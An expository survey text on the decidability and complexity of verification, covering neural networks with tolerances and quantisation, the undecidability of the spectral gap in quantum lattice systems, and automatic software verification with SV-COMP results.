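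### Verification with a tolerance

Engineers rarely care whether an output exactly equals a limit. Bournez and colleagues therefore study a version of verification with a tolerance δ, which is a positive fraction. Given a network, a region of allowed inputs and a target region, here the unsafe outputs, the correct answer is:

- "yes" if some allowed input gives an output within a distance δ of the unsafe region
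- "no" if every allowed input gives an output more than 2δ away from it

This is a promise problem, meaning an algorithm has to be right only when one of the two cases holds. If the closest output is between δ and 2δ away, either answer is acceptable.

For example, let the inputs of σ(σ(x)) range from 0 to 1, so that the highest output is about 0.67504, and let δ be 0.001. If outputs of 0.68 or more are unsafe, the closest output is 0.00496 away and the answer must be "no". If the unsafe region starts at 0.676, the distance is 0.00096, which is less than δ, so the answer must be "yes" even though the network is safe. If it starts at 0.6765, both answers are allowed. A "yes" can therefore be a false alarm, but a "no" means that the network is safe, because it is never allowed when an output comes within δ of the unsafe region.

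The gap between δ and 2δ makes the problem decidable. An algorithm can choose finitely many test inputs, close enough together that moving from any allowed input to the nearest test input changes the output by at most δ/4. It calculates the necessary spacing from the weights, which give a bound on how fast the output can change. It then computes the output for each test input with an error of at most δ/4, and answers "yes" if any result is within 3δ/2 of the unsafe region. In a "yes" case, some result is at most δ + δ/4 + δ/4 = 3δ/2 away. In a "no" case, every result is more than 7δ/4 away. Approximate values are therefore enough to tell the two cases apart, so ties no longer matter.

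This algorithm is impractical for images, since even 100 test values for each of 784 pixels give 10^1568 inputs. But checking a single input is fast, so a suitable input is a short proof of a "yes" answer. Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and other common smooth activations such as GELU and Swish, even if no layer has more than six neurons. Their theorem doesn't cover softmax or attention, so it doesn't apply to transformers.

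The hardness proof uses a network of smooth neurons to imitate a ReLU network that has four neurons per layer. In each layer of the smooth network, four neurons copy the current values and two more approximate a ReLU. A sigmoid neuron can copy a value because the sigmoid curve is almost straight near 0. For instance, 400 · (σ(x/100) − 1/2) is approximately x, and gives 0.99999 for x = 1. If the total error stays below δ/4, the "yes" and "no" cases remain separate, so a fast verifier for smooth networks could also verify ReLU networks quickly.

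A tolerance therefore removes the doubt about decidability, but verification remains as hard as it is for ReLU networks. The result also holds for iterated networks if the step limit is written in unary. If the limit is written in binary, the calculation needs so many digits that the proof fails, and the complexity is an open question.

The meaning of the tolerance depends on which neurons it applies to. Isac and colleagues show how to turn any specification made of linear inequalities into a condition on a single output neuron. For example, if the requirements are y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0, the network can compute −ReLU(−y1) − ReLU(−y2), which is at least 0 exactly when both hold. A tolerance on this neuron limits the total violation of the two requirements. Isac and colleagues consider it more intuitive to define the tolerance on every neuron in the network, which is a different condition. Competitions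 between verifiers also have to choose a numerical tolerance for checking counterexamples.

Kojelis and Lutz show how much can depend on exactness in graph neural networks, which process linked items such as social media accounts. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, a sigmoid network with a fixed number of layers and whole-number weights can give different outputs for any two graphs that a standard comparison algorithm tells apart in as many rounds as the network has layers. No ReLU network with a fixed number of layers can do this for graphs of every size. But the sigmoid network's outputs may differ by arbitrarily little. If the outputs must differ by a fixed margin, ReLU networks can recognise some properties that sigmoid networks can't.

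### Quantised networks

Quantisation makes verification decidable for every activation function, because an algorithm can run the network on each of its finitely many inputs. For a network that takes 28-by-28 greyscale images with 256 brightness levels, this would take about 10^1888 runs.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) analyses how hard the problem is for ReLU networks. It compares two kinds of specification. A linear specification is a list of linear inequalities. A bit-vector specification can refer to individual bits, for example by requiring that the last bit of the output is 0. The paper also distinguishes networks whose weights are already in the final number format from networks that have exact fractions as weights and come with a separate instruction such as "run this with 16 bits".

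| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, to be run in fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, to be run in floating-point format with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, to be run in any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME |

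The table concerns the search for a violation. In an already quantised network, each input number is about as long as a weight, so an input that causes a violation is a short proof that one exists. A separate instruction can specify a format with far longer numbers. The instruction "Use 1,000,000 bits" is short, but writing down one number in that format takes a million binary digits.

An algorithm can still check such long numbers with little memory if they are fixed-point. It guesses the input one bit at a time and keeps track of the carries in every neuron, without ever storing an entire number. Adding two numbers on paper works the same way, since it requires only the current column and the carry.

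Floating-point numbers consist of digits and an exponent that places the point, as in 2.5 × 10^6. Adding two of them requires shifting the digits of the smaller number until the points line up. If the exponents may be very long, the shift can be enormous, and the algorithm has to store all the digits in between. The general floating-point problem might therefore be harder than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. Fixing the exponent width removes the difficulty. This restriction is realistic, since bfloat16 and 32-bit floating point, for example, have exponents of the same width and differ only in precision.

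Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved the PSPACE-hardness result in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* and concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify than idealised ones. Alsmann and colleagues object that the hardness comes from the specification language, not quantisation. Their own results suggest that the specification language and the number format both matter. Bit-vector specifications are no harder than linear ones if the network is already quantised, and the problem becomes harder only if bit-vector specifications are combined with a format that allows exponentially long numbers. Henzinger and colleagues need both in their proof, which stores entire truth tables in numbers with 2^k bits. With k = 20, each number has about a million bits, whereas the quantised networks they have in mind typically use 4 to 8.

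Even so, quantised networks can be harder to verify in practice. Rounding turns the ReLU function into a staircase with many steps, so linear programming no longer works well. Henzinger and colleagues made exact verification of quantised networks up to a thousand times faster, but noted that tools for idealised networks could handle much larger networks.

Quantisation matters more for graph neural networks. Isac and colleagues note that verification is undecidable for certain models of these networks, but *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) shows that it becomes decidable if the numbers have a fixed width. One of the paper's examples is a network for detecting social media bots that should flag every account sending at least 100 messages per minute. The specification covers graphs with any number of accounts, so there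 are infinitely many possible inputs even though each number has only finitely many values.

### When a proof about real numbers fails on a computer

Many verifiers prove statements about an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds after nearly every operation, so it computes a slightly different function and the proof may not apply to it.

A tiny network shows how large the difference can be. In exact arithmetic,

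ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

equals x for every x between 0 and 1. In 32-bit floating point, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The sum is therefore rounded down to 16,777,216 for all of these inputs, and the network always outputs 0. A correct proof that the output equals the input would be worthless for the network that actually runs.

Two machines with identical weights can also produce different outputs if they add up a neuron's inputs in different orders. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then adding 1 again gives 16,777,216, but adding the two 1s first gives 16,777,218.

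These weights are deliberately extreme, but the problem also occurs in realistic networks. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard demonstrated it in 2020 on a network after a verifier had proved its idealised version robust. According to Henzinger and colleagues, Jia and Rinard used small numerical differences to construct inputs that fooled the floating-point version. Mirco Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner built a network that meets or violates its specification depending on the number of bits, and observed similar discrepancies in practical networks. Alsmann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that verification tools still assume real-number arithmetic.

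There are two ways to close the gap. One is to verify the exact bit-level computation, which remains NP-complete for linear specifications, but the proof then holds only for a particular number format and order of operations. The other is to prove that the idealised network is safe by a margin larger than the largest possible rounding error. A "no" answer to the tolerance problem guarantees that every output is more than δ away from the unsafe region, so the deployed network is also safe if rounding never changes the output by more than δ. The verifier must also control its own rounding errors, since it usually runs on floating-point hardware too.

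### Weights that are known only digit by digit

A weight might instead be given only as a program that produces its digits one after another, the opposite extreme from a fixed number of bits. Numbers with such a program are called computable real numbers. They include all fractions, as well as numbers such as π and e.

With weights of this kind, even very simple questions can be undecidable. For any program T, we can define a weight whose n-th decimal digit is 1 if T stops at exactly step n and 0 otherwise. We can compute that digit by running T for n steps. The weight is 0 if and only if T never stops, so no algorithm can decide for every T whether the weight is 0, or whether a network that multiplies its input by this weight always outputs 0.

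The difficulty comes entirely from how the weight is described. The weight is 10^−n if T stops at step n and 0 if T never stops. Both values are rational, and anyone given the weight as a fraction could answer the question at once. A trained network's file contains the actual bits of each weight, so this problem does not arise.

*A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) uses computable real numbers to argue that some demands for trustworthy AI may be impossible to meet on digital hardware. One of its theorems shows that no algorithm can compute a classification exactly if two of the classes come arbitrarily close together. An example is labelling a picture "bright" if its average brightness is at least 1/2. An algorithm that receives better and better approximations of the brightness must answer after finitely many of them. If the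 brightness is exactly 1/2, those approximations are also consistent with a slightly lower value that needs the other label.

Another theorem shows that for every training algorithm and every fixed number of examples, there is a network that the algorithm cannot recover from examples of the network's behaviour. Whichever examples it receives, the algorithm produces weights that differ by more than a chosen amount from those of every network that computes the same function as the original.

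Boche and colleagues themselves show that both impossibility results depend on exact real numbers. If the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, an algorithm can store the correct label for each input in a table. If the weights and data are whole numbers, a training algorithm can exactly recover every network of a given architecture. This result guarantees only that some suitable set of examples exists, not that ordinary training data would be enough.

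The same dependence affects related work that Boche and colleagues cite, including proofs that no algorithm can find certain networks for classification or for reconstructing images from measurements, even though those networks exist. These proofs are also set in the continuous domain. By contrast, the undecidability proofs for recurrent networks and the link to Tarski's problem need only fractions as weights.

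Boche and colleagues also prove that if the original real-number task is not computable, no algorithm can tell for every real input whether the version with rounded inputs gives nearly the same answer. This matters if the specification describes a physical quantity, such as the true brightness of a scene, rather than the bits that reach the network. But if no input comes within a known distance of the boundary between two labels, finitely many digits are enough to choose the right label, so an exact answer is unnecessary, as with the tolerance δ.

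## The physical case: the undecidability of the spectral gap

Some questions about physical materials are also undecidable, even when a short list of numbers describes the material completely. One is whether a material has a spectral gap. The proofs encode a Turing machine in a grid of particles, much as Siegelmann and Sontag encoded one in a recurrent network.

### A grid of particles and its energies

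A quantum system can have only certain energies. Its state of lowest energy is the ground state, and the spectral gap is the difference between the lowest energy and the next one.

Physicists often model a solid as a grid of fixed particles. Each particle has d basic states, and neighbours interact the same way throughout the grid. At most three matrices specify a square grid: one for neighbours in a row, one for neighbours in a column, and one for single particles. These matrices and the grid's size determine every energy the grid can have.

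A real sample has so many particles that physicists usually study the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles goes to infinity. They then ask whether the gap stays open as the grid grows. A standard example is the transverse-field Ising chain, a row of tiny magnets in a sideways field of strength g. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, use it as a test case because its exact solution is known. For g above 1, the gap approaches 2(g − 1) as the chain grows, so it approaches 1 if g is 1.5. If g is exactly 1, the gap shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/L, where L is the length of the chain.

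Much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures depends on whether it has a spectral gap. In a gapped material, distant particles are nearly independent of each other. When a gap closes, the material can change phase. Xu and colleagues count several gap questions among the long-standing open problems of physics, including the Yang–Mills mass gap, which concerns the theory behind the forces inside atomic nuclei.

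### The theorem for two-dimensional grids

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such interaction, whether the grid is gapped or gapless. In the paper, a system is gapped if, for all sufficiently large grids, it has a single ground state and a gap larger than some fixed positive number. It is gapless if, in the limit, the energies above the ground state form a continuous range. Some systems are neither, but every system used in the proof either has a gap of at least 1 or is gapless.

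The problem therefore remains undecidable even without borderline cases. Allowing a tolerance makes verification decidable for sigmoid networks, but here even a rough estimate of the gap would distinguish the two cases, and no algorithm can always provide one.

The proof starts with a universal Turing machine. For each input n, it constructs an interaction that makes the grid gapped if the machine halts on n and gapless if it runs forever. The construction has five parts.

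The number d is the same for every input n, so the matrices never get bigger. Cubitt and colleagues instead encode n in the digits of one of the numbers in the interaction, so longer inputs need more digits. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so the interaction for n = 13 contains an angle proportional to the binary fraction 0.1101.

Phase estimation is a quantum algorithm that measures an angle to a chosen number of binary digits. The result is exact if the angle has no more digits than that. A quantum Turing machine uses this algorithm to write n on its tape, and the universal machine then runs with n as its input. The same rules work for every n.

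**A computation in the ground state.** A ground state can contain a record of a computation, even though nothing in it changes over time. Richard Feynman found a way to do this by combining many snapshots of the computation in one quantum state, each labelled with its time. The interaction adds energy to any combination in which one snapshot doesn't lead to the next according to the machine's rules, so the state of lowest energy contains the complete, correct history. A further term adds energy if the machine halts.

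This would distinguish halting from running forever if the added energy didn't shrink. But for a history of T steps, the added energy is proportional to 1/T² (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026, *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*). Larger grids have room for longer histories, so in the limit the energy would be zero in both cases.

To prevent this, Cubitt and colleagues run many copies of the computation, each on a tape of limited length. They set the lengths using square tiles with marked edges, designed by Raphael Robinson. The interaction adds energy wherever neighbouring edges don't match. If all the edges match, the tiles can cover the plane only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains squares whose sizes are the powers of 4, and squares of each size recur throughout the grid. One copy of the computation runs along an edge of each square,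 so the size of the square fixes the length of the tape.

If the machine halts, every square with a long enough edge adds a small amount of energy that no longer depends on the size of the grid. A grid ten times as wide has about a hundred times as many of these squares, so the total grows without limit. If the machine never halts, no square adds this energy. Squares too small to hold the whole input can give wrong results, but Cubitt and colleagues calculate their contribution in advance and subtract it. Breaking the pattern could also avoid the added energy, but each mismatch adds energy of its own and disturbs only a limited area, and they choose the numbers so that breaking the pattern never lowers the total energy.

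**From energy to gap.** The last part combines this computing system with a simple gapless one and gives every particle one extra state. The combined grid has energy 0 when all particles are in their extra state. It also has a range of energies that starts at E, the lowest energy of the computing system, and becomes continuous in the limit. All its other energies are at least 1.

If the machine halts, E rises above 1 as the grid grows. The lowest energy is then 0 and the next is at least 1, so the grid is gapped. If the machine never halts, E stays below 0. The ground state is then at the bottom of the continuous range, so the grid is gapless.

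In *Ask an unbounded question, get an uncomputable answer*, Aaronson observes that phase estimation is the only part of the construction that uses quantum mechanics. He also explains that fixing d matters because, if d could grow with the machine, the result would follow easily from a 1966 theorem that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary set of tiles covers the plane. In 1993, Seth Lloyd had already described physical systems that are gapped if and only if a given machine halts. The advance in 2015 was to prove undecidability for a kind of system that physicists actually study, in which identical particles interact only with their neighbours.

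### A single row of particles

One-dimensional systems are usually much easier to analyse. For chains with a gap, some algorithms provably find the ground state in polynomial time. Robinson's method also fails in one dimension, because no finite set of tiles can force a row to have a pattern that never repeats. Any long enough row must use some kind of tile twice, and the section from the first use up to the second can then be repeated forever.

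Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues nevertheless proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018; journal version 2020) that the problem is undecidable for chains. Their proof replaces the tiles with a particle state called a marker. Markers divide the chain into segments, and each segment is the tape for one copy of the computation.

If the machine runs out of tape before it halts, a penalty raises the segment's energy by at least about 1/T³, where T is the number of steps the machine took. Every segment also gets a bonus that lowers its energy, but the bonus is always smaller than the penalty. It shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer, and for 10 particles it is already below 10^−308.

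If the machine never halts, every segment has a penalty that outweighs its bonus, so the chain's energy never falls below zero. If the machine halts, a segment of some length w has just enough tape and gets a bonus with no penalty. A chain of N particles has room for about N/w such segments, so its lowest energy falls without limit as N grows.

Bausch and colleagues then combine the chain with a simple gapped system and a gapless one, much as in two dimensions, but the outcome is reversed. The chain is gapless if the machine halts and has a gap of at least 1 if it runs forever.

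As a result, the efficient algorithms for gapped chains assume a gap, but no algorithm can check in general whether a chain has one. If the machine halts only after a very long time, calculations on shorter chains find a simple ground state and a constant gap, with no sign that the gap will close at a greater length.

### Bounds on the gap of an infinite system

Both theorems concern finite grids with open edges as their size goes to infinity. The edges can affect whether the system has a gap. In the AKLT chain, a well-studied magnetic model, states at the ends close the gap even though the interior is gapped. Xu and colleagues therefore study the bulk gap, a property of an infinite system without edges.

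They define it by what happens if someone changes the system in a limited region. In a ground state, no such change lowers the energy. A ground state has a bulk gap of at least γ if every change a satisfies

energy cost of a ≥ γ × (size of the part of a that leaves the ground state).

A system may have several ground states, and its bulk gap is the largest γ that any of them can have (strictly, the least upper bound of these values).

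#### Certified upper bounds

Xu and colleagues give an algorithm that produces upper bounds on the bulk gap. It starts with a trial value of γ and a finite window of the infinite system. It then checks whether any consistent set of measurement averages in the window satisfies the inequality for changes that stay away from the window's edge. These changes affect only interactions inside the window, so they alter the energy by the same amount as in the infinite system. If no set of averages satisfies the inequality, the bulk gap must be below γ.

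Each such test is a semidefinite program, a standard kind of optimisation problem involving matrices. The algorithm also limits how complicated the changes may be, and raises this limit as the window grows. Every γ above the true gap fails once the window is large enough, so the bounds converge to the gap. For the Ising chain with g = 1.5, where the gap is 1, the bound fell from 1.98 with a window of 5 particles to 1.19 with a window of 13.

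They also applied the method to the kagome antiferromagnet, in which magnetic particles sit at the corners of triangles that touch only at those corners. Two neighbouring particles have the lowest energy when they point in opposite directions, but the three particles in a triangle can't all point opposite to each other. Minerals such as herbertsmithite approximately follow this model. A 2011 numerical study found strong evidence of a gap, but one from 2017 found signs that there is none.

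For windows of 5, 13, 27 and 45 particles, the best upper bounds were 2.01J, 1.25J, 1.02J and 0.94J, where J is the strength of the interaction. The bulk gap is therefore at most 0.94J, while the best earlier bound was 1.214J. The studies that found a gap estimated it at no more than about 0.13J, so the new bound doesn't settle the dispute. The calculation also used floating-point numbers without accounting for rounding errors, as many network verifiers do. Xu and colleagues expect that an existing method could turn such results into exact bounds with a reasonable amount of computation.

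#### Why there are no such lower bounds

The same paper proves that no algorithm can produce lower bounds that converge to the bulk gap for every system. The proof starts from the chains of Bausch and colleagues and gives each particle an extra state, A, with all its other states classed as type B. Each A next to a B adds 2 units of energy.

Suppose every particle is in state A. Changing some of them to B creates at least two boundaries between A and B, which add at least 4 units of energy. If the machine never halts, the B particles can't lower the energy, so the all-A state is a ground state with a gap of at least 4. If the machine halts, a long enough stretch of B particles has an energy below −4, which more than offsets the energy of two boundaries. No ground state then contains any A, and a further interaction between the B particles makes the system gapless.

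Convergent lower bounds would therefore decide the halting problem. One could run the machine while computing better and better lower bounds. Either the machine would halt, or a bound would eventually rise above 0 and prove that it never does.

There is also no algorithm that can determine in advance how long it will take to compute the upper bounds to a given accuracy. For these chains, an upper bound within 1 of the true gap would show whether the gap is 0 or 4, and therefore whether the machine halts.

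Even checking a proposed ground state is undecidable. If the all-A state isn't a ground state, some change in a finite region lowers its energy, and a search will find that change, but no general method can always confirm that the all-A state is a ground state when it is one. For any computable rule for choosing how large a region to check, some chain has an all-A state that passes every test in that region but is not a ground state.

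The three theorems can be compared directly:

| Result | System | If the machine halts | If it never halts | Convergent bounds that no algorithm can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubitt and colleagues | Two-dimensional grid with open edges | Gap of at least 1 | Gapless | Upper |
| Bausch and colleagues | Chain with open ends | Gapless | Gap of at least 1 | Lower |
| Xu and colleagues | Infinite chain | Gapless | Bulk gap of at least 4 | Lower |

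The first row seems to conflict with the algorithm for upper bounds. If the grid is gapless whenever the machine runs forever, the upper bounds should eventually fall below 1, proving that the machine never halts. Computing these bounds while also running the machine would then decide the halting problem. Xu and colleagues conclude that for some inputs on which the machine never halts, the grid is gapless with open edges but has a positive bulk gap. Whether a material counts as gapped can therefore depend on the definition used.

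### How small changes affect the constructions

The proof for chains requires two energies to cancel exactly. Each marker adds 1/2 to the total energy, and each segment lowers it by 1/2 plus the tiny bonus. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia prove that raising the energy of a marker from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε makes the problem decidable, however small ε is.

The extra energy outweighs the bonus of every sufficiently long segment. With ε = 10^−100, this already applies to segments of nine or more particles. A machine that needs more tape than the shorter segments provide gives a gapped chain, just like a machine that never halts. An algorithm therefore only has to examine chains up to a fixed length, which it can calculate from ε and the other constants.

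Bausch and colleagues expected their construction to still work under small changes of this kind, because the main penalties and bonuses are of ordinary size. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia point out that the marker's extra energy must instead be compared with the bonus that remains after the cancellation, which is much smaller.

The chains of Xu and colleagues are just as sensitive. If each particle in state A has extra energy ε, replacing a stretch of more than 4/ε A particles with B particles always lowers the total energy. No ground state then contains any A particles, and every chain in the family is gapless whether or not the machine halts.

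It is unclear whether the two-dimensional construction is equally fragile. It relies on a rigid pattern of tiles, not on one finely balanced number, and Castilla-Castellano and Lucia know of no comparably simple change that would disrupt it. Nobody has yet proved that some family of systems stays undecidable under all small changes to the interaction, or that no such family exists.

### What the theorems imply about real materials

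Aaronson warns against concluding that some real object behaves in a way no computer could predict. For a grid of any fixed size, an algorithm can calculate all the energies from a finite matrix, so undecidability arises only in the limit of infinite size. The calculation may still be impossible in practice, because even a 10-by-10 grid of two-state particles requires a matrix with 2^100, or about 10^30, rows.

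The theorem does not show that any particular open question, such as the Yang–Mills problem, is unanswerable, which is the other misreading. Aaronson compares the theorem with the undecidability of polynomial equations in whole numbers, which logicians proved around 1970. Number theorists kept solving particular equations after that, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

Cubitt and colleagues agree on both points of fact. They prove that, for some specific systems, whether there is a gap is independent of the axioms of mathematics, but say that their methods can't identify those systems or show that any famous problem is among them. They also call their models highly artificial. They never calculated d, the number of states per particle, and Aaronson guesses that it is at least in the tens of thousands. Many models that physicists study have two or three. For one class of chains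 with two states per particle, Sergey Bravyi and David Gosset proved that the gap problem is decidable.

Cubitt and colleagues differ from Aaronson in what they emphasize. They see the result as a warning about the common practice in physics of simulating larger and larger systems and extrapolating. In their construction, a grid can look gapless at every size up to some threshold and then suddenly have a gap of 1. The threshold can be arbitrarily large, and no algorithm can calculate it from the interaction. Cubitt and colleagues suggest that this is a new kind of phase transition, driven by size instead of temperature. Aaronson is less surprised that no algorithm can answer such a general question about systems of unlimited size.

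Both views are compatible with the theorem. It proves that extrapolation can't work for every system, but not that it often fails for the systems physicists care about. Bausch and colleagues also note that sudden changes with size can occur even in decidable constructions, in two-dimensional systems with very few states per particle.

The limit may even be the wrong thing to study. If a chain had a gap up to 10^100 particles and lost it beyond that, it would be gapless by definition, but every sample anyone could make would have a gap.

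### Why another property of the same grids is decidable

Decidability also depends on the property being tested. Frustration-freeness is decidable for each fixed d on the same grids. This is Shiraishi's property that one state minimises all the local interactions at once.

In the proof, the condition for a grid of a given size is a set of polynomial equations whose unknowns are the entries of the two interaction matrices for neighbours. There are 2d⁴ unknowns, however large the grid is. By Hilbert's basis theorem, any infinite list of polynomial equations in a fixed number of unknowns has the same solutions as some finite part of the list. Grids beyond a certain size therefore add no new conditions.

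Shiraishi proves that the cutoff size grows at least as fast as the busy beaver function as d increases. That function gives the longest time a halting machine with a given number of states can run, and it eventually exceeds every computable function. For some values of d, no finite grid size settles the spectral gap question for every interaction. If one did, checking that size would be an algorithm for an undecidable problem.

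### Comparison with neural networks

The physical systems correspond closely to iterated networks, and only loosely to feedforward ones:

| | Grid of particles | Iterated network | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete description | Interaction matrices | Weights | Weights |
| What can grow | Number of particles | Number of steps | Nothing |
| Decidable version | A grid of fixed size | A fixed limit on steps | The ordinary question |
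| Undecidable version | Whether the gap stays open in the limit | Whether a state is ever reached | None for ReLU networks and linear specifications |

Like a neural network's weights, an interaction is a finite list of numbers that determines everything the system does. The spectral gap problem is thus a second example of a question about a system that an algorithm cannot always answer, even from the system's complete description. The question is about the combined effect of applying the rule in that description everywhere, without limit.

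The resemblance is weaker for memory. Siegelmann and Sontag's network stores its whole tape in the digits of a few activations. The physical construction stores only the input in the digits of the interaction and spreads the tape over many particles, each with the same d basic states, so more memory requires more particles. This makes the grid more like a transformer that reads texts of unlimited length, and the proof for transformer encoders also uses tilings.

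The physical theorems still need interactions whose matrix entries can have any number of digits. If every entry had 16 bits, there would be only finitely many interactions for each d, so the problem would be decidable. A problem about a network with 16-bit weights can still be undecidable if the network's starting text or state can be any length.

Increasing the size of a grid is like letting a network run for longer. A grid whose gap opens only beyond some threshold corresponds to an iterated network that meets its specification for a very long time and then violates it. In both cases, no algorithm can compute how far to test before extrapolating safely to all sizes or running times. But physicists use the infinite limit mainly because it approximates large samples, whereas a network's operator may be able to limit how many steps it runs.

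If the bulk gap is known to be either 0 or at least 1, a search can eventually confirm that there is no gap, just as a search can eventually confirm a violation in a network, but no general method can confirm every positive gap. Physicists have still proved that particular systems are gapped, including the interior of the AKLT chain, and have developed certified lower bounds on the gap for frustration-free systems. Like the search for an invariant of a neural controller, these methods can succeed on important cases without working on all of them.

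In both fields, researchers construct the undecidable examples by choosing interactions or weights that simulate a Turing machine, and nobody has shown that nature or training produces anything similar. The effect of small disturbances is better understood for networks. Blanc and Bournez proved that reachability is decidable for every robust system of the kind they study, whereas the spectral gap results cover only particular constructions. The disturbances also differ, since Blanc and Bournez allow a new error at every step, while Castilla-Castellano and Lucia make one fixed change to the interaction.

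The analogy fails for feedforward networks of fixed size because their computation ends at the last layer and leaves no limit to take. The spectral gap theorems therefore give no reason to think that verifying these networks is undecidable. The closest physical counterpart is a single finite grid. Its energies are computable, but the matrix that determines them grows exponentially with the number of particles, much as the number of activation patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

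## The software case: verifying programs despite Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies fully to ordinary software, because a programmer can write any loop. People still prove programs correct, including operating system kernels and compilers. They can do so because a proof has to work for only one program, and programmers rarely write code whose behaviour depends on an arbitrary Turing machine.

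### Four ways to verify one loop

This loop doubles a whole number n, which is at least 0:

```
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    s = s + 2
    i = i + 1
```

The specification is that the loop always stops and that s then equals 2n.

To prove that the loop stops, one looks for a ranking function, a whole-number quantity that falls every round and stays above zero while the loop runs. Here n − i is a ranking function because it starts at n and falls by 1 each round, so the loop stops after n rounds. Every loop that always stops has a ranking function, namely the number of rounds left, but the proof needs a formula for it that can be checked. If each round instead ran one more step of an arbitrary program T until T stopped, finding that formula would mean finding out whether T stops.

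To prove that s ends up as 2n, one can use an invariant, like those that prove a neural controller safe for unlimited time. The invariant here is "s = 2i and i is at most n":

1. It holds at the start, when s and i are both 0.
2. If it holds before a round, it holds afterwards, because s + 2 = 2(i + 1), and i was below n.
3. When the loop stops, i is no longer below n. By the invariant i is also at most n, so i = n and s = 2n.

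Abstract interpretation finds invariants automatically by tracking approximate values, such as ranges. When n = 10, the range of s is 0 to 0 at first, 0 to 2 after one round and 0 to 4 after two. If a bound keeps growing, the tool replaces it with infinity to avoid following every round. It then checks that another round cannot take s below 0, so "s is 0 or more" is an invariant.

This analysis always finishes, and the range contains every value that s can have, so the tool can certify that s is never negative. But the range also contains values that s never has, such as 7. If the specification is that s ends at 20, the tool has to return "unknown", even though the program is correct. A more precise analysis that tracks equations between variables would find s = 2i, but it would take more computation.

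Some programming languages make the programmer supply the reasons. In Dafny, the programmer writes the invariant next to the loop, along with a "decreases" clause that contains the ranking function. An automatic solver checks both, and Dafny rejects the program if the check fails. Like Rocq's type checker, Dafny rejects some correct programs until the programmer rewrites them or adds annotations. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that most software developers have never learned the logic needed to write such annotations.

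All of this assumes whole numbers of unlimited size. In C, an ordinary integer usually has 32 bits, so s overflows if n is above 1,073,741,823. Proving C code correct therefore requires limiting n or using a larger number type in the code.

### How often automatic tools succeed

The yearly Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, measures how well automatic tools do. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report how 61 verifiers performed on 36,402 tasks in the language C. Each task asks whether a program has one of six properties:

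- it never calls a certain function, which usually marks an error
- it uses memory safely
- it releases all its memory before it ends
- its integers never overflow
- its parallel threads never interfere through unprotected access to the same data
- it always terminates

For programs with unlimited memory, all six are undecidable in general. The tools had 15 minutes of processor time per task. A tool gained 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly identified violation, but lost 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, so giving no answer was better than guessing. For many types of task, a tool also had to supply evidence, such as an invariant or a path to the error, which a separate program had to confirm.

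The table shows the winner of each category. For all tasks together, it also includes CPAchecker, which came second but solved more tasks than the winner.

| Category | Tool | Tasks | Solved | Not solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching an error | CPAchecker | 14,375 | 8,053 (56%) | 6,322 | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | Symbiotic | 4,145 | 3,834 (92%) | 311 | 0 | 2 |
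| Parallel programs | Deagle | 3,124 | 2,513 (80%) | 611 | 1 | 3 |
| Overflow | UParalizer | 8,218 | 6,700 (82%) | 1,518 | 0 | 0 |
| Termination | PROTON | 2,146 | 1,780 (83%) | 366 | 1 | 0 |
| Software systems | Mopsa | 4,394 | 1,920 (44%) | 2,474 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | UAutomizer | 36,402 | 16,550 (45%) | 19,852 | 7 | 3 |
| All tasks | CPAchecker | 36,402 | 21,632 (59%) | 14,770 | 4 | 0 |

The unsolved tasks include some that a tool answered correctly but without confirmed evidence. CPAchecker had 930 of these.

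Deciding whether a program terminates is the halting problem, which is undecidable, yet PROTON answered 83% of the termination tasks correctly and only one incorrectly. We can therefore predict little from undecidability alone about how well a tool will do on a given collection of programs.

The percentages depend heavily on which programs are in the collection, as detailed scores from SV-COMP (2026) show. In the memory safety category, 3,271 of the 4,145 tasks come from Juliet, a suite of small artificial programs for testing bug-finding tools. CPAchecker got the maximum score on these, so it solved them all. It solved only 543 of the other 874 tasks, or 62%, compared with 92% for the whole category. Juliet also supplies about three quarters of the overflow tasks.

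A set called "Hardness" has a similar effect on the first category, where it makes up 6,789 of the 14,375 tasks. CPAchecker solved about 4,000 more of these than UAutomizer did, which accounts for most of its lead in total tasks solved. UAutomizer still won overall because the final score weights the six categories equally.

The "software systems" category is the closest to everyday code, and its results vary the most. On the largest set, where verifiers check whether Linux device drivers can reach an error, Mopsa earned 78% of the available points. For overflow in BusyBox, a collection of Unix tools, the best score was 14 out of 100. For Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines from each other, it was 71 out of 1,014. The competition included 836 tasks from this module, up from 146 a year earlier, and this harder material is part of the reason the category's average fell.

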